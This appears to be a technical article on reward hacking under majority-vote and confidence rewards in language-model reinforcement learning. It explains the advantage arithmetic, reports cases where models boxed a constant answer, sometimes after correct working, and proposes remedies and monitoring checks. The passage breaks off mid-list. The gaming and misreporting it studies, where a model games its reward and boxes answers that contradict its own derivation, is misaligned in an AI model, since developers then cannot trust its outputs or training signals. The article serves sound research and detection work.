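# Formatting exploits in consensus-based rewards: how models gain agreement without being correct

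## How a vote among a model's own answers becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by using a reward function to give its behaviour a numerical score, then updating the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers now use it widely to improve how language models reason through problems in mathematics, science and programming. The score usually comes from comparing the model's answer with a known correct answer. Newer methods instead use a consensus reward, which doesn't require a known answer. They sample several answers to each question from the model itself and reward the ones that match the most common answer.

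Models often improve under consensus rewards, but some also end up writing the same symbol as the final answer to every question, which produces perfect agreement regardless of the question. This is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the designers wanted it to measure. It is also specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The constant answer earns a high reward because of the simple arithmetic the training loop uses to calculate it.

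### Training with an answer key

Researchers call the model under training the policy, since it amounts to a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. With an answer key, one training step runs like this:

1. The training program picks a batch of questions and gives each one to the policy as a prompt.
2. The policy writes several complete responses to each question. Each response is a rollout. Sampling involves chance, so rollouts for the same question differ in their working and often in their final answer.
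3. A small program, the parser, extracts the final answer from each rollout.
4. The reward function compares that answer with the ground truth, meaning the correct answer known independently of the model. A match earns 1 and a mismatch 0.
5. An update to the model's weights makes the better-scoring rollouts more likely and the worse-scoring ones less likely.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, describes training the first of them, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on 32 questions per step with 16 rollouts each, for a total of 512 responses per step. Over the whole run, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

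The parser is needed because a rollout can run to thousands of words, and a simple rule cannot grade all of it as a teacher would. The prompt therefore asks for the final answer in an answer box, usually written with `\boxed{}`, a command that prints a frame around its contents in LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a parser of about a dozen lines. It collects every boxed expression in the text and keeps the last one, and it looks for phrases such as "final answer:" only when it finds no box. A second function returns 1 if the extracted string equals the reference string and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of the working above the box.

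Comparing answers as strings can mark a correct answer wrong, because the same number can be written as 1/2 or 0.5. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, addressed this partly by using a language model to rewrite the questions. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c, an integer that is easy to parse. With precautions like these, rule-based checking is fairly reliable. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calls it "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", which is plausible for questions with a known answer, since nothing the model writes can change the reference answer.

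### From reward to update

A reward of 1 means little on its own. If every rollout for an easy question earns 1, none of them deserves encouragement over the others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1 and much of the later work, handles this by scoring each rollout against the others for the same question. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

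Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage, so the working is reinforced or discouraged as much as the boxed answer, even when only the boxed answer determined the reward.

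The subtraction matters more than the division by spread. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, treat the division as optional, and their comparison of reward sources gave almost the same results with or without it.

Two further parts of the algorithm restrain the update. Clipping limits how much the training objective can improve from changing a token's probability in a single update. A KL penalty lowers the objective as the policy moves away from a reference model, often the model before training. DeepSeek set the penalty's coefficient very low, at 0.001, and *DAPO* removed the penalty on the grounds that training for long reasoning has to take the model far from its starting point.

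### Replacing the key with a vote

The answer key is the part that does not scale. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, point out that scoring can be fully automatic and every new task will still need its own answer, test or criterion, which is expensive to produce in expert fields. Expert judgment does cost a lot: PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports recruiters offering that rate to attorneys whose work is to teach and grade models. (Grading legal work is a different job from writing answer keys for mathematics, so the figure is only an indication.)

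Money cannot buy correct answers to problems that nobody can solve. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that superhuman performance will require training in settings where humans may not know the correct solutions, so the model must supply its own feedback.

The vote that replaces the answer key was first used to answer questions, with no training involved. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 responses to each question, extracted the final answers and returned the most frequent one. They hypothesized that a problem usually has several valid lines of reasoning that lead to its one correct answer, while mistaken lines of reasoning are less likely to agree on an answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's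 PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4%.

In that setting the model's weights stay fixed, so counting its answers doesn't change how often they agree, and the level of agreement is evidence about the question. Training on the vote removes this protection, because each update changes the model that produces the next round of answers.

Earlier researchers had fine-tuned models on majority answers, typically for a single round. In spring 2025, two groups put the vote inside the reinforcement learning loop and recomputed it at every step. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) called their method Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (*TTRL*) because it trains on the unlabelled test questions. It draws 64 responses per question for the vote and trains on 32 of them. Shafayat and colleagues called theirs Self-Rewarded Training. In most of their runs, each step used 16 questions, with 32 responses per question,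 all used for both voting and training. Both groups reported large gains in accuracy.

The reward is almost the same in the two methods. Let answer(y) be whatever the parser extracts from rollout y, and let â be the most frequent extracted answer in the group. Then

r(y) = 1 if answer(y) = â, and 0 otherwise.

This is the majority-vote reward, and â is the pseudo-label, the answer used in place of ground truth. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *JURY-RL* that researchers use "majority" to mean a plurality, so three votes out of eight are enough if no other answer has more, and a fixed rule can settle ties.

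Almost nothing else in the loop has to change. In their experiments, Wilson and colleagues computed both kinds of reward by comparing the last box in the rollout with a target, and only the target differed: one reward used the reference answer and the other used the vote. When the vote picks the correct answer, the two rewards are identical for every rollout and produce identical updates.

### Eight rollouts

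Suppose the question is how many edges a cube has, and the policy writes eight rollouts. Five end in the correct answer, 12, and the other three end in 6, 8 and 24.

The majority answer is 12, so the five rollouts that ended in 12 earn a reward of 1 and the other three earn 0. The average reward is 5/8, or 0.625, and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375), about 0.484. Each rollout that ended in 12 therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.625)/0.484 = +0.77, and each of the others has (0 − 0.625)/0.484 = −1.29. For this group, an answer key would have given the same numbers, but the vote doesn't require one.

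Suppose the question had instead asked for the number of corners of the cube, which is 8, and the same eight answers came back. None of the numbers would change, because the formula does not use the correct answer. The five wrong rollouts would still get +0.77, and the single correct one would still get −1.29.

Go back to edges, and let the policy drift towards putting 0 in the box.

| Answers in the eight boxes (truth: 12) | Average reward with answer key | Average reward with vote | Advantage of the most common answer, with vote | Advantage of the other answers, with vote |
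|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five 12s, then 6, 8 and 24 | 0.625 | 0.625 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Seven 0s and one 12 | 0.125 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| Eight 0s | 0 | 1 | 0 | (none) |

The average reward under the vote is the share of rollouts that gave the most common answer. It reaches its maximum of 1 when all eight boxes hold the same thing, whether that is 12, 0 or a question mark. From the top row to the bottom, accuracy falls while the average reward rises.

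In the middle row, one rollout still has the right answer, and it is pushed downwards, more strongly than any other rollout in the table is pushed in either direction. Chen and colleagues give the general rule. If the leading answer has a vote share of v, each rollout that gave it has an advantage of √((1 − v)/v), and each rollout that did not has −√(v/(1 − v)). As v approaches 1, the first quantity approaches 0 and the second falls without limit, although in a group of eight it cannot go below −2.65, the value for a single dissenting rollout. With an answer key, the signs in this row would be reversed, giving the lone 12 an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven zeros −0.38.

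In the bottom row, every reward equals the average, so the numerator of the advantage is zero for all eight rollouts. The spread is also zero, and implementations commonly add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The advantage is therefore 0 for every rollout, and the reward no longer contributes to training on this question.

This stall can happen with any group-relative scoring, not only with a vote. *DAPO* describes it for questions that every rollout gets right under an answer key, and its training program drops such groups and samples more until the batch is full. Training would also stall under an answer key if all eight rollouts wrongly answered 0, because no answer would score higher than the others. But the key would give that group an average reward of 0, which anyone watching the run would notice, while the vote gives it a perfect score.

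The policy can still change when the advantage is zero. The KL penalty, if there is one, still pulls it towards the reference model, and updates from other questions change the same weights. But the reward no longer helps the policy move away from the agreed answer. If one rollout in a later group does return to 12, the group is back in the middle row, and the update makes that rollout less likely again.

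The same arithmetic holds for every question in the training set, so a policy that puts 0 in every box has an average reward of 1, the highest possible. Shafayat and colleagues conclude that producing an identical response to every input is an optimal policy under their own method's objective. Training won't necessarily lead there, because a policy that gave the correct answer in all its rollouts would also average 1. Which of the two training arrives at depends on where the model starts and which is easier to reach.

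### Extraction and vote as separate points of failure

A rollout's reward depends on two separate steps. The program first extracts the text that counts as the rollout's answer, then compares it with the answer chosen by the vote.

The parser can misread a rollout when extracting its answer. It may miss a correct answer because of odd formatting, or it may count 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers and split the votes of rollouts that agree. Some rollouts contain no readable answer, and without a rule for handling them, "no answer" could win the vote and earn the reward. Shafayat and colleagues hold the vote only among the rollouts that yield an answer, and they discard the question if none does. Better parsing can fix extraction errors like these.

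A parser cannot fix a wrong target. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows a rollout whose working correctly arrives at 68.4 grams but whose box contains 0. The rollout received a reward of 1.0 because all the other boxes also contained 0. The parser extracted the final answer correctly. If the target had come from an answer key instead of the vote, the same parser would have led to a reward of 0.

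The vote counts only what each rollout puts in the answer box. With an answer key, the dataset supplies the target, but with a vote, the target comes from the policy's own boxed answers. A habit of putting a certain symbol in the box therefore changes the answers and the target together, whatever the working above it contains. Chen and colleagues call this a formatting hack, in which the policy can maximise agreement without being correct by repeatedly inserting a frequent symbol in the box.

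## One boxed number for every question: the collapse of Self-Rewarded Training

Shafayat and colleagues saw a model develop this habit when they applied Self-Rewarded Training to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. At first, the model improved about as much as it did when trained with an answer key. By step 1,200, it was answering every question with a boxed 1 and a few unrelated words around it.

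### The experiment

Each of the 512 rollouts in a step could run to 3,072 tokens, and the untrained model sometimes reached that limit before finishing. A rollout with no readable answer isn't counted in the vote and cannot match the target, so it gets no reward. Training therefore favours responses that reliably end in a boxed answer, which is harmless as long as something also favours correct answers.

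To turn rewards into updates, Shafayat and colleagues used REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), a simpler relative of GRPO. It compares each rollout with the average reward of the other rollouts for the same question:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (k − 1)

Here k is the number of rollouts, 32. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so under a vote the advantages stay between −1 and 1. If 28 rollouts agree, each of them gets an advantage of 1 − 27/31 = +0.13, and each of the other four gets 0 − 28/31 = −0.90. If all 32 agree, every advantage is 0, as under GRPO.

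The reward also included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. A penalty this small does little to keep the model from drifting away from the reference model, because the estimated divergence would have to reach 1,000 to cancel the reward for matching the majority once.

Shafayat and colleagues trained separately on three sets of questions:

- DAPO, about 17,000 mathematics questions released with the training system of the same name
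- MATH-12k, 12,000 problems from an older and easier collection called MATH
- AIME problems from 1983 to 2023

For comparison, they also trained on each set with ground-truth answers. They tested the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the AMC, the qualifying competition for the AIME, and averaged accuracy over 32 responses to each question. The code and datasets are public. Producing the final results takes about 1,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, which is small for the field.

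### Early gains and a sudden fall

On DAPO, accuracy on the test questions at first rose about as fast with majority-vote rewards as with true labels. Shafayat and colleagues found that the majority answer was correct more often than the average rollout on three of their test sets, which they call a generation-verification gap. When this gap exists, training every rollout towards the majority answer can raise average accuracy.

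Accuracy peaked between 400 and 600 steps. After that, the training reward and the KL divergence from the reference model jumped together, and accuracy fell on all three tests. Judged by the training reward alone, the collapse would have looked like a sudden improvement. The run with true labels kept improving steadily.

The timing rules out one explanation. At 16 questions per step, a single pass through DAPO takes more than 1,000 steps, so accuracy peaked roughly halfway through the first pass. The model wasn't memorising answers to questions it had already practised on. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a steady supply of fresh questions is part of the problem, because it rewards a way of agreeing that carries over to questions the model has never met. Boxing the same number every time carries over perfectly. (They saw no such fall when they trained on just the 30 questions of AIME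 2024.)

They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base, which is twice the size, had different pre-training, and had not been further trained on reasoning tasks. The results followed a similar pattern.

| Training questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | Early gains, then collapse | Collapse |
| MATH-12k | Gains similar to those from true labels | Stable |
| AIME 1983–2023 | Similar to true labels or better, over 10 passes | Mixed |

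The replication makes it unlikely that the collapse on DAPO was specific to one model. The evidence that training stays stable on MATH-12k is weaker. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that three other Qwen models, with 1.7, 3 and 8 billion parameters, declined sharply in performance during majority-vote training on MATH. So a fairly easy set of questions doesn't guarantee a stable run.

Better settings probably would not have prevented the DAPO run's collapse. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the same questions as the DAPO run and got the same rise and fall. They then varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the KL penalty and the number of rollouts. Some of these greatly changed when the collapse came, but nearly every setting ended in decline. Even with the most stabilising choices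 combined, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. The starting model also mattered. Under the same reward, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had failed by step 40, while a Qwen model that had already learned from worked solutions showed no collapse during the run.

A revised version of Shafayat and colleagues' paper adds experiments on synthetic reasoning tasks and reports that the early phase of training improves the votes as well as the answers, so each round gives the next one better targets to learn from. This is the most encouraging finding for the method, since it means the model isn't just catching up with the majority answers it started with. But the paper still finds that prolonged training leads to "sudden and complete performance collapse".

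### What the collapsed model wrote

Shafayat and colleagues printed a model's responses to three questions from before training and after 1,200 steps. The first question asks how many perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, and the correct answer is eight. Before training, the model began sensibly, working out that the square root of 2023 is about 44.98 and that only the squares of multiples of 5 up to 44 could count. After training, its whole response was `espionage— \boxed{1}`.

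The second question asks for the value of 2³ − 1³ + 4³ − 3³ + … + 18³ − 17³, which is 3159. The trained model wrote `drained, \boxed{1} Zac MemoryStream`. For the third, about the number bases in which 17 divides 97, it wrote `-/////\boxed{1}`.

The untrained model was sometimes wrong, as when it gave 4046 for the sum of cubes, but it was attempting the sum, and a different question would have produced a different number. After training, its boxed answer no longer depended on the prompt at all.

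The text outside the box had also stopped affecting the reward. In ordinary training, nobody grades the working directly, but good working raises the reward by making a correct answer more likely. Once the model boxes 1 regardless of the question, a careful derivation and the word "espionage" get the same reward. Only the KL penalty still favours normal mathematical prose, and it is very weak, so the text can drift into anything that leaves the box intact. This is consistent with the sharp rise in the model's entropy during the collapse. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, and the text around the box had become close to random even though the answers were completely predictable.

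Very short responses also have an advantage because a model that boxes its answer within a few tokens never loses reward by hitting the 3,072-token limit before answering.

A model can exploit this reward while still writing coherent text. The science model in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* wrote plausible working before boxing its zeros. Any constant answer would be optimal under this reward, and the model here may have settled on 1 simply because it already wrote 1 slightly more often than other short answers. DAPO's questions have integer answers, so a boxed 1 would never have looked out of place.

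### Stopping early and storing the votes

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies, the simplest of which is to stop training before the collapse. They held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 questions, and used the correct answers to those questions to check accuracy during training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so stopping when accuracy on the held-out questions peaked left the model close to its best on the other sets too.

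Early stopping takes little effort, and it works because the fall in accuracy is easy to see when answers are checked against true labels. But it requires some labelled questions, and the method is meant to work without them. The matching peaks across test sets suggest that labelled questions from a related topic might be enough, although all of the test sets here were competition mathematics and so closely related. Early stopping also only preserves the gains made so far. On DAPO, the model trained with true labels kept improving after the one trained on majority votes had peaked.

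Detecting the jump in KL divergence requires no labels, so the jump could serve as an alarm. But the damage may already be under way when it appears, and someone would have to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

Their second remedy was to set the targets before training. They had the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B vote on every question, stored the winning answers, and trained against these pseudo-labels as if they were an answer key. This made training much more stable, and the model performed comparably to the version that votes again at every step.

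Stored labels stay the same when the model's answers change. Suppose 2% of the stored labels are 1. A model that boxes 1 for every question would then get an average reward of 0.02. If the labels came from a fresh vote at every step, the same model would get an average reward of 1, because its own answers would supply the labels.

With stored labels, training keeps rewarding the error wherever the original majority was wrong. Stored labels also miss the improvement in the votes that the revised paper reports. This seems to have mattered little in the original comparison, and Shafayat and colleagues concluded that updating the labels during training may not bring substantial benefits and can make training unstable. Whether to use stored labels probably depends on how long training is meant to last. Fresh votes have little time to improve on the stored ones in a short run, but they could improve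 a good deal in a long run if the model didn't collapse first.

### Why hard questions bring the collapse sooner

The third remedy came from comparing the datasets. The model collapsed on the hard DAPO dataset but stayed stable on the easier MATH-12k. Shafayat and colleagues hypothesised that difficulty speeds up the collapse, because the model can more easily abandon what it learned in pre-training and optimise agreement instead when questions are hard.

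On an easy question where 28 of 32 rollouts agree, a stray boxed 1 gets an advantage of 0 − 28/31 = −0.90, so training strongly discourages it. On a hard question where the answers are scattered and the most common answer has only four votes, a stray 1 gets 0 − 4/31 = −0.13, which discourages it only slightly. If five rollouts happen to box a 1 on that hard question, 1 becomes the majority answer, and each of the five gets 1 − 4/31 = +0.87.

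More generally, suppose the model boxes 1 in a share h of its rollouts whatever the question, and otherwise answers as before. If the leading answer used to have a share s of the votes, it now has (1 − h)s. The constant wins when h is larger than that, which works out as

h > s / (1 + s)

For the easy question, s is 28/32, and the habit has to take over about 47% of rollouts before it wins the vote. For the hard one, s is 4/32, and 11% is enough. Each win strengthens the habit, and because the model uses the same weights for all questions, the habit also grows on the easier ones until it starts winning there. This picture is simplified, since a real model's habits vary from question to question, but it would explain why the collapse is so sudden, because little changes until the constant wins some votes, and then each win makes the next one easier.

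Other kinds of reward hacking show a similar pattern. *SimHack* (2026), a study of models trained to write code, found that training on easy tasks before difficult ones led to detectable hacking earlier than many other orderings. The paper suggests this happens because correct solutions are rarer on difficult tasks, so they compete less with hacks the model has already found. Models can also be more likely to cheat on hard tasks without further training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted exploitable flaws in games such as Wordle and found that most models used them more often as the games got harder. In the voting case, correct answers compete even less with the hack, because votes are the only advantage they can have over the constant answer.

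### Training on the easiest third

Shafayat and colleagues therefore kept only the easiest third of DAPO. They selected it in two ways, both using 32 responses per question from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before Self-Rewarded Training. One version used ground truth to keep the questions the model most often got right. The other kept the questions where the most common answer had the largest share of responses, which can be measured without ground truth.

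Neither version collapsed in three passes through the data. Accuracy on the test questions was comparable to that from training on all of DAPO with true labels, although both versions used only a third of the questions and the second used no answer key. The KL divergence stayed only slightly above that of training with true labels, and the entropy did not rise sharply. Qwen3-14B-Base also stayed stable on the same subsets, even though a different model had selected them.

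The size of the subset probably doesn't explain this. He and colleagues found that majority-vote training stayed stable on random samples of up to 128 DAPO questions but led to reward hacking on samples of 512 or more. The easy third has well over 5,000 questions. Their model was much smaller, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that difficulty was what mattered.

It is unclear whether the easy subset prevents the collapse or only postpones it. The training reward rose quickly and then settled at around 0.9, meaning that about 29 of 32 rollouts agreed on average. That much agreement leaves little training signal. The average absolute advantage is at most about 0.19, compared with 0.52 when half of the rollouts agree. Shafayat and colleagues think this weak signal is probably why the model didn't learn to exploit the reward with the same amount of compute.

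That leaves the incentive in place, because a constant answer would still raise the reward from 0.9 to 1. The remaining push is weak, but it is still towards agreement. Three passes through a third of DAPO also take only about as many steps as one pass through all of it, which is roughly twice as many as the full-dataset run took to reach its peak. Shafayat and colleagues did not observe the collapse in this run, but they say it could still happen with more training.

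Leaving out the hard questions also creates a practical problem. Self-training is most attractive for problems whose answers nobody knows, and many of those will be hard for the model too. A developer could start with the easy third and add harder questions later, but in *SimHack* that ordering led to earlier hacking. Shafayat and colleagues never added the other two-thirds in their stable runs.

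## Correct working, wrong box: models that solve the problem and then report zero

The model that boxed 1 for every question had also stopped doing mathematics, so its outputs don't show whether it could still solve the problems. In two other documented cases, the model worked out the right answer in its response and then put 0 in the answer box.

### From 142 to 0

*Co-rewarding* compares several ways of training without an answer key and prints the trained models' responses to one question. The question defines m/n as the irreducible fraction equal to

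3 + 1/(3 + 1/(3 + 1/3))

and asks for m + n. The model trained on majority votes starts with the innermost fraction and works outwards:

1. 3 + 1/3 = 10/3.
2. The next layer is 3 + 3/10 = 33/10.
3. The whole expression is 3 + 10/33 = 109/33.
4. So m = 109, n = 33, and m + n = 142.

Every line is right, and 142 is the correct answer. But the response has one more sentence, which gives m + n as `\boxed{0}`.

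According to the paper, the model boxed 0 to match its other rollouts and so collect the highest reward. An arithmetic slip can't explain the 0, because there was no arithmetic left to do. The accuracy of the pseudo-labels also supports the paper's explanation, since under majority voting it rose briefly and then fell to near zero.

Because the grader checks only the boxed answers, a model that solves every problem but boxes 0 gets the same near-zero accuracy as one that can't solve any. The paper doesn't report how many responses still contained sound working. It prints this example without naming the model or the training step.

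A second case study in the paper is weak evidence that the habit is tied to the box itself. The question comes from CRUX, a benchmark about predicting what short programs return. The program deletes plus signs from text, and the input is `hbtofdeiequ`. The prompt asks for the answer in a labelled field of a JSON record instead of a box. The model trained on majority votes explains that the text contains no plus signs and correctly returns it unchanged. If the same checkpoint gave both responses, it could still report a correct answer when the format was different. The paper doesn't state whether it did, and the change of subject could also explain the difference.

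### Two science problems with the same boxed answer

The other case is the science model that worked out 68.4 grams and boxed 0, Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* describes its training. Each step used 64 questions. The model wrote 16 responses to each question for the vote and trained on the first eight, for a total of 512 training rollouts per step, the same number as in Self-Rewarded Training.

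The researchers had also filtered the questions before training. They sampled 16 responses to each one from the starting model and kept only the questions it got right between 1 and 15 times, so the model had already solved every remaining question at least once.

The paper shows two rollouts from step 846. In the first, the model must find how much sucrose to add to 100 grams of water to get a mole fraction of 0.0348. It finds that this takes 0.2 moles and multiplies by 342 grams per mole to get 68.4 grams. In the second, a torque τ₀ drives a wheel against a friction of kω, where ω is the wheel's speed, and the model must find the maximum speed. The wheel stops speeding up when the torque and friction are equal, so the answer is τ₀/k, which the model writes in its working. In both rollouts, the model then boxes 0 and earns the full reward.

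One of these answers should be a mass and the other a formula, so the box no longer reflects even the kind of answer each question calls for. Zero is also absurd, because it would mean a sugar solution with no sugar and a driven wheel that never turns.

The same paper tried majority-vote rewards on several models, with 1,024 training questions in each run:

| Model | Training questions | Result under majority vote |
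|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | Improvement, then stable |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Science | Improvement |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Science | Temporary gains, then collapse after 500 steps |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Science | Sharp jump in reward, then falling performance |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Mathematics | Falling performance while the reward rose |

The paper plots accuracy in these runs as curves and doesn't give the values. Its general settings specify 496 updates per run, but the zeros appeared at step 846, so that run evidently lasted longer.

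Only the model with extra mathematical pre-training held up, including on science questions. The paper concludes that a model needs strong prior knowledge of a subject to benefit from this kind of reward. That is plausible, but the table includes only one such model.

Shafayat and colleagues suspected that a steady supply of fresh questions helped cause the collapse they saw. Fresh questions may speed up the collapse, but the science model collapsed while training repeatedly on the same 1,024 questions. At 64 questions per step, it had seen each one about 31 times by step 500.

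### Measuring whether the working supports the answer

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* also has a measure that bears directly on these rollouts. It calls a response faithful if the working contains what is needed to justify the final answer and is consistent with it. OpenAI's o3 model acts as the judge and gives each response one of three scores:

- 1 if the working would lead to the stated answer
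- 0.5 if it heads towards the answer but has major gaps
- 0 if it doesn't support the answer

The judge's score doesn't depend on correctness, so a wrong answer that follows from wrong working scores 1. The judge's instructions list contradicting an earlier derived statement as a reason to give 0, so both boxed zeros should score 0.

The researchers checked o3 against two other judge models on 16 responses. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.75 with one and 0.65 with the other. This is substantial agreement, but the sample is very small.

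The paper mainly uses the measure to explain a different failure. When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained on eight mathematics questions with an answer key, it soon reached a very high reward, but its working often didn't support its correct answers. The paper takes this as a sign that the model had memorised the answers. The boxed zeros are the reverse, correct working followed by a wrong answer. Both failures would get a low score, so a low score alone doesn't show whether an answer was memorised or corrupted.

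The paper reports no faithfulness score for the collapsed science model. Its main plots wouldn't have shown the problem either, because they cover only correct responses and would leave out nearly every boxed zero.

Faithfulness seems to matter for how well voting works. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning raised its faithfulness, and the model then improved under majority-vote rewards. Fine-tuning on the same questions with only the final solutions didn't produce this improvement. Further pre-training on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text strengthened the effect of the worked reasoning but couldn't replace it. This suggests that a model is safer to train on votes if its answers already depend on its working. But fine-tuning on long solutions changes a model in many ways, so the experiment doesn't show that faithfulness itself caused the improvement.

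### A rule about the box alone

These are the clearest examples of a formatting exploit because the responses contain the correct answer. A model that boxes a wrong answer after wrong working may just be bad at the problem, but here the model solved the problem and went wrong only when it filled in the box. It seems to have learned to put 0 in the box, whatever comes before it.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) gives a general explanation. Voting rewards depend on the answer, and training applies them to every token in the response, including the answer itself. Training can therefore increase the reward by making certain answer tokens more likely, without improving the policy's reasoning.

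This shortcut is easy to learn because the 0 in the box is the same for every question while the working varies, so the updates that favour the 0 add up across the whole training set. This is an inference from the algorithm, since neither paper includes a token-by-token analysis of the learning.

Changing only the box also incurs only a small KL penalty. Suppose the untrained model would have put 0 in a particular box once in 10,000 attempts. Making that 0 certain adds ln(10,000), or about 9.2, to the divergence for the whole response. With the coefficient of 0.001 used for the science model, the penalty is less than 0.01, compared with a reward of 1. Replacing the working with random words would add to the divergence at almost every token. The penalty is therefore too weak to prevent the exploit, but it slightly favours keeping the working intact.

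### Is incoherent text a later stage?

The model that wrote "espionage" before boxing 1 had also stopped producing sound working. It may have gone through a stage like the science model's, with sound working but the same answer every time, before its text became incoherent.

Some of the evidence fits this. Once the boxed answer is always the same, the reward no longer depends on the working. In *Co-rewarding*, majority-vote training on DAPO questions shortened responses, while training with an answer key lengthened them. The science model may also just have had less time to deteriorate. Its rollouts come from about 350 steps after its collapse began, whereas those printed by Shafayat and colleagues come from at least 600 steps after accuracy peaked.

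But a model could also keep solving the problem correctly and then boxing the constant, as the science model did. Once its rollouts all agree, the reward no longer changes the working, and the KL penalty pulls the text back towards ordinary prose. The working is more likely to break down if some rollouts still disagree or run out of tokens before boxing an answer, because training then continues to favour responses that box the constant quickly.

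It therefore seems more likely that these are two different outcomes, and that the coherent one sometimes turns into the incoherent one. This is a guess, because the two runs used different models, subjects and algorithms, and neither paper includes responses from successive stages of the same run. Saving a few rollouts every 50 steps would be an easy way to check.

### Two checks that need no answer key

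A simple check for boxed zeros is to compare the last result in the working with the answer in the box, such as 142 with 0 for the continued fraction. A short program could do this for numerical answers but would struggle with τ₀/k, so a second model is a better reader. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses a model similarly, giving it the question and the reasoning and having it predict the answer. A developer could adapt this by removing the box from a sample of rollouts, collecting the second model's predictions, and tracking how often they differ from the boxed answers.

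Some mismatches will be false alarms. A model might derive 109/33, add the numerator and denominator without writing the sum, and correctly box 142. This could happen often on DAPO, where many questions end with an extra step that makes the answer an integer. The second model might also solve the problem itself instead of following the working, and then every wrong answer would look like a corrupted box. Checking whether the mismatch rate rises from its level before training would help with both problems.

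The other check is to count how many different boxed answers appear across questions. The parser has already extracted the answers, so this takes almost no extra compute. A batch of 64 unrelated questions should produce many different majority answers, but it produces only one if the model always boxes 0.

Developers more often measure agreement within a single question. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, track the share of rollouts that give the majority answer and count the distinct answers to each question. These measures can't reveal this exploit, because a model that is always right also gives one answer per question. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the 30 questions of AIME 2024, it settled on a single answer to nearly every question and its accuracy stayed high. Rising agreement isn't a warning sign either. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*,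 the majority-vote reward rose almost as fast in a run trained on true labels as in one trained on the vote itself.

Counting distinct answers works less well when few answers are possible, as with multiple-choice questions. It can also show the problem late, because a constant answer may spread through many rollouts before it wins many votes. The share of all rollouts that box the most common answer is a more sensitive measure, if the developer compares it with the same model's share before training.

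The two checks fail in different places. The first two rows below correspond to documented cases, and the others are possibilities that a developer should expect:

| What the model does | Derived result against box | Different answers across questions |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem, then boxes 0 | Mismatch | One |
| Writes unrelated words, then boxes 1 | No result to compare | One |
| Solves the problem, then boxes the first number in the question | Mismatch | Many |
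| Writes false working that ends in 0, then boxes 0 | Match | One |
| Makes the same mistake in every rollout for a question and boxes the result | Match | Many |

Rollouts with no derived result need their own category, because excluding them would make the model that wrote "espionage" look fine on the first check. Neither check catches the case in the last row, where the working supports the boxed answer and the answers vary from question to question, as they would if the model were right.

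## Repeated symbols and filler: how rewards for confidence are exploited

Confidence rewards, like voting, can train a model without an answer key. They score a rollout by the probabilities the model gave its own tokens, on the assumption that models tend to be more certain when they are right. This requires no parser or vote, so a model gains very little by boxing the same symbol every time. The known exploits instead affect the whole response. Some models repeat themselves until they reach the length limit, and others write almost nothing.

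### Four ways to score certainty

Before writing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Let p_t be that distribution at position t, T the number of tokens in the response y, and V the size of the vocabulary. He and colleagues compare four confidence rewards:

- Token-level entropy: r = −(1/T) Σ_t H(p_t), where H(p_t) = −Σ_v p_t(v) ln p_t(v). Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token, and the minus sign turns low entropy into a high reward.
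- Trajectory-level entropy: r = (1/T) Σ_t ln p_t(y_t). Despite the name, this is the average log-probability of the tokens the model actually wrote.
- Self-certainty: r = (1/T) Σ_t D_KL(U ‖ p_t). This is the average KL divergence between p_t and the uniform distribution U, which gives every token the probability 1/V.
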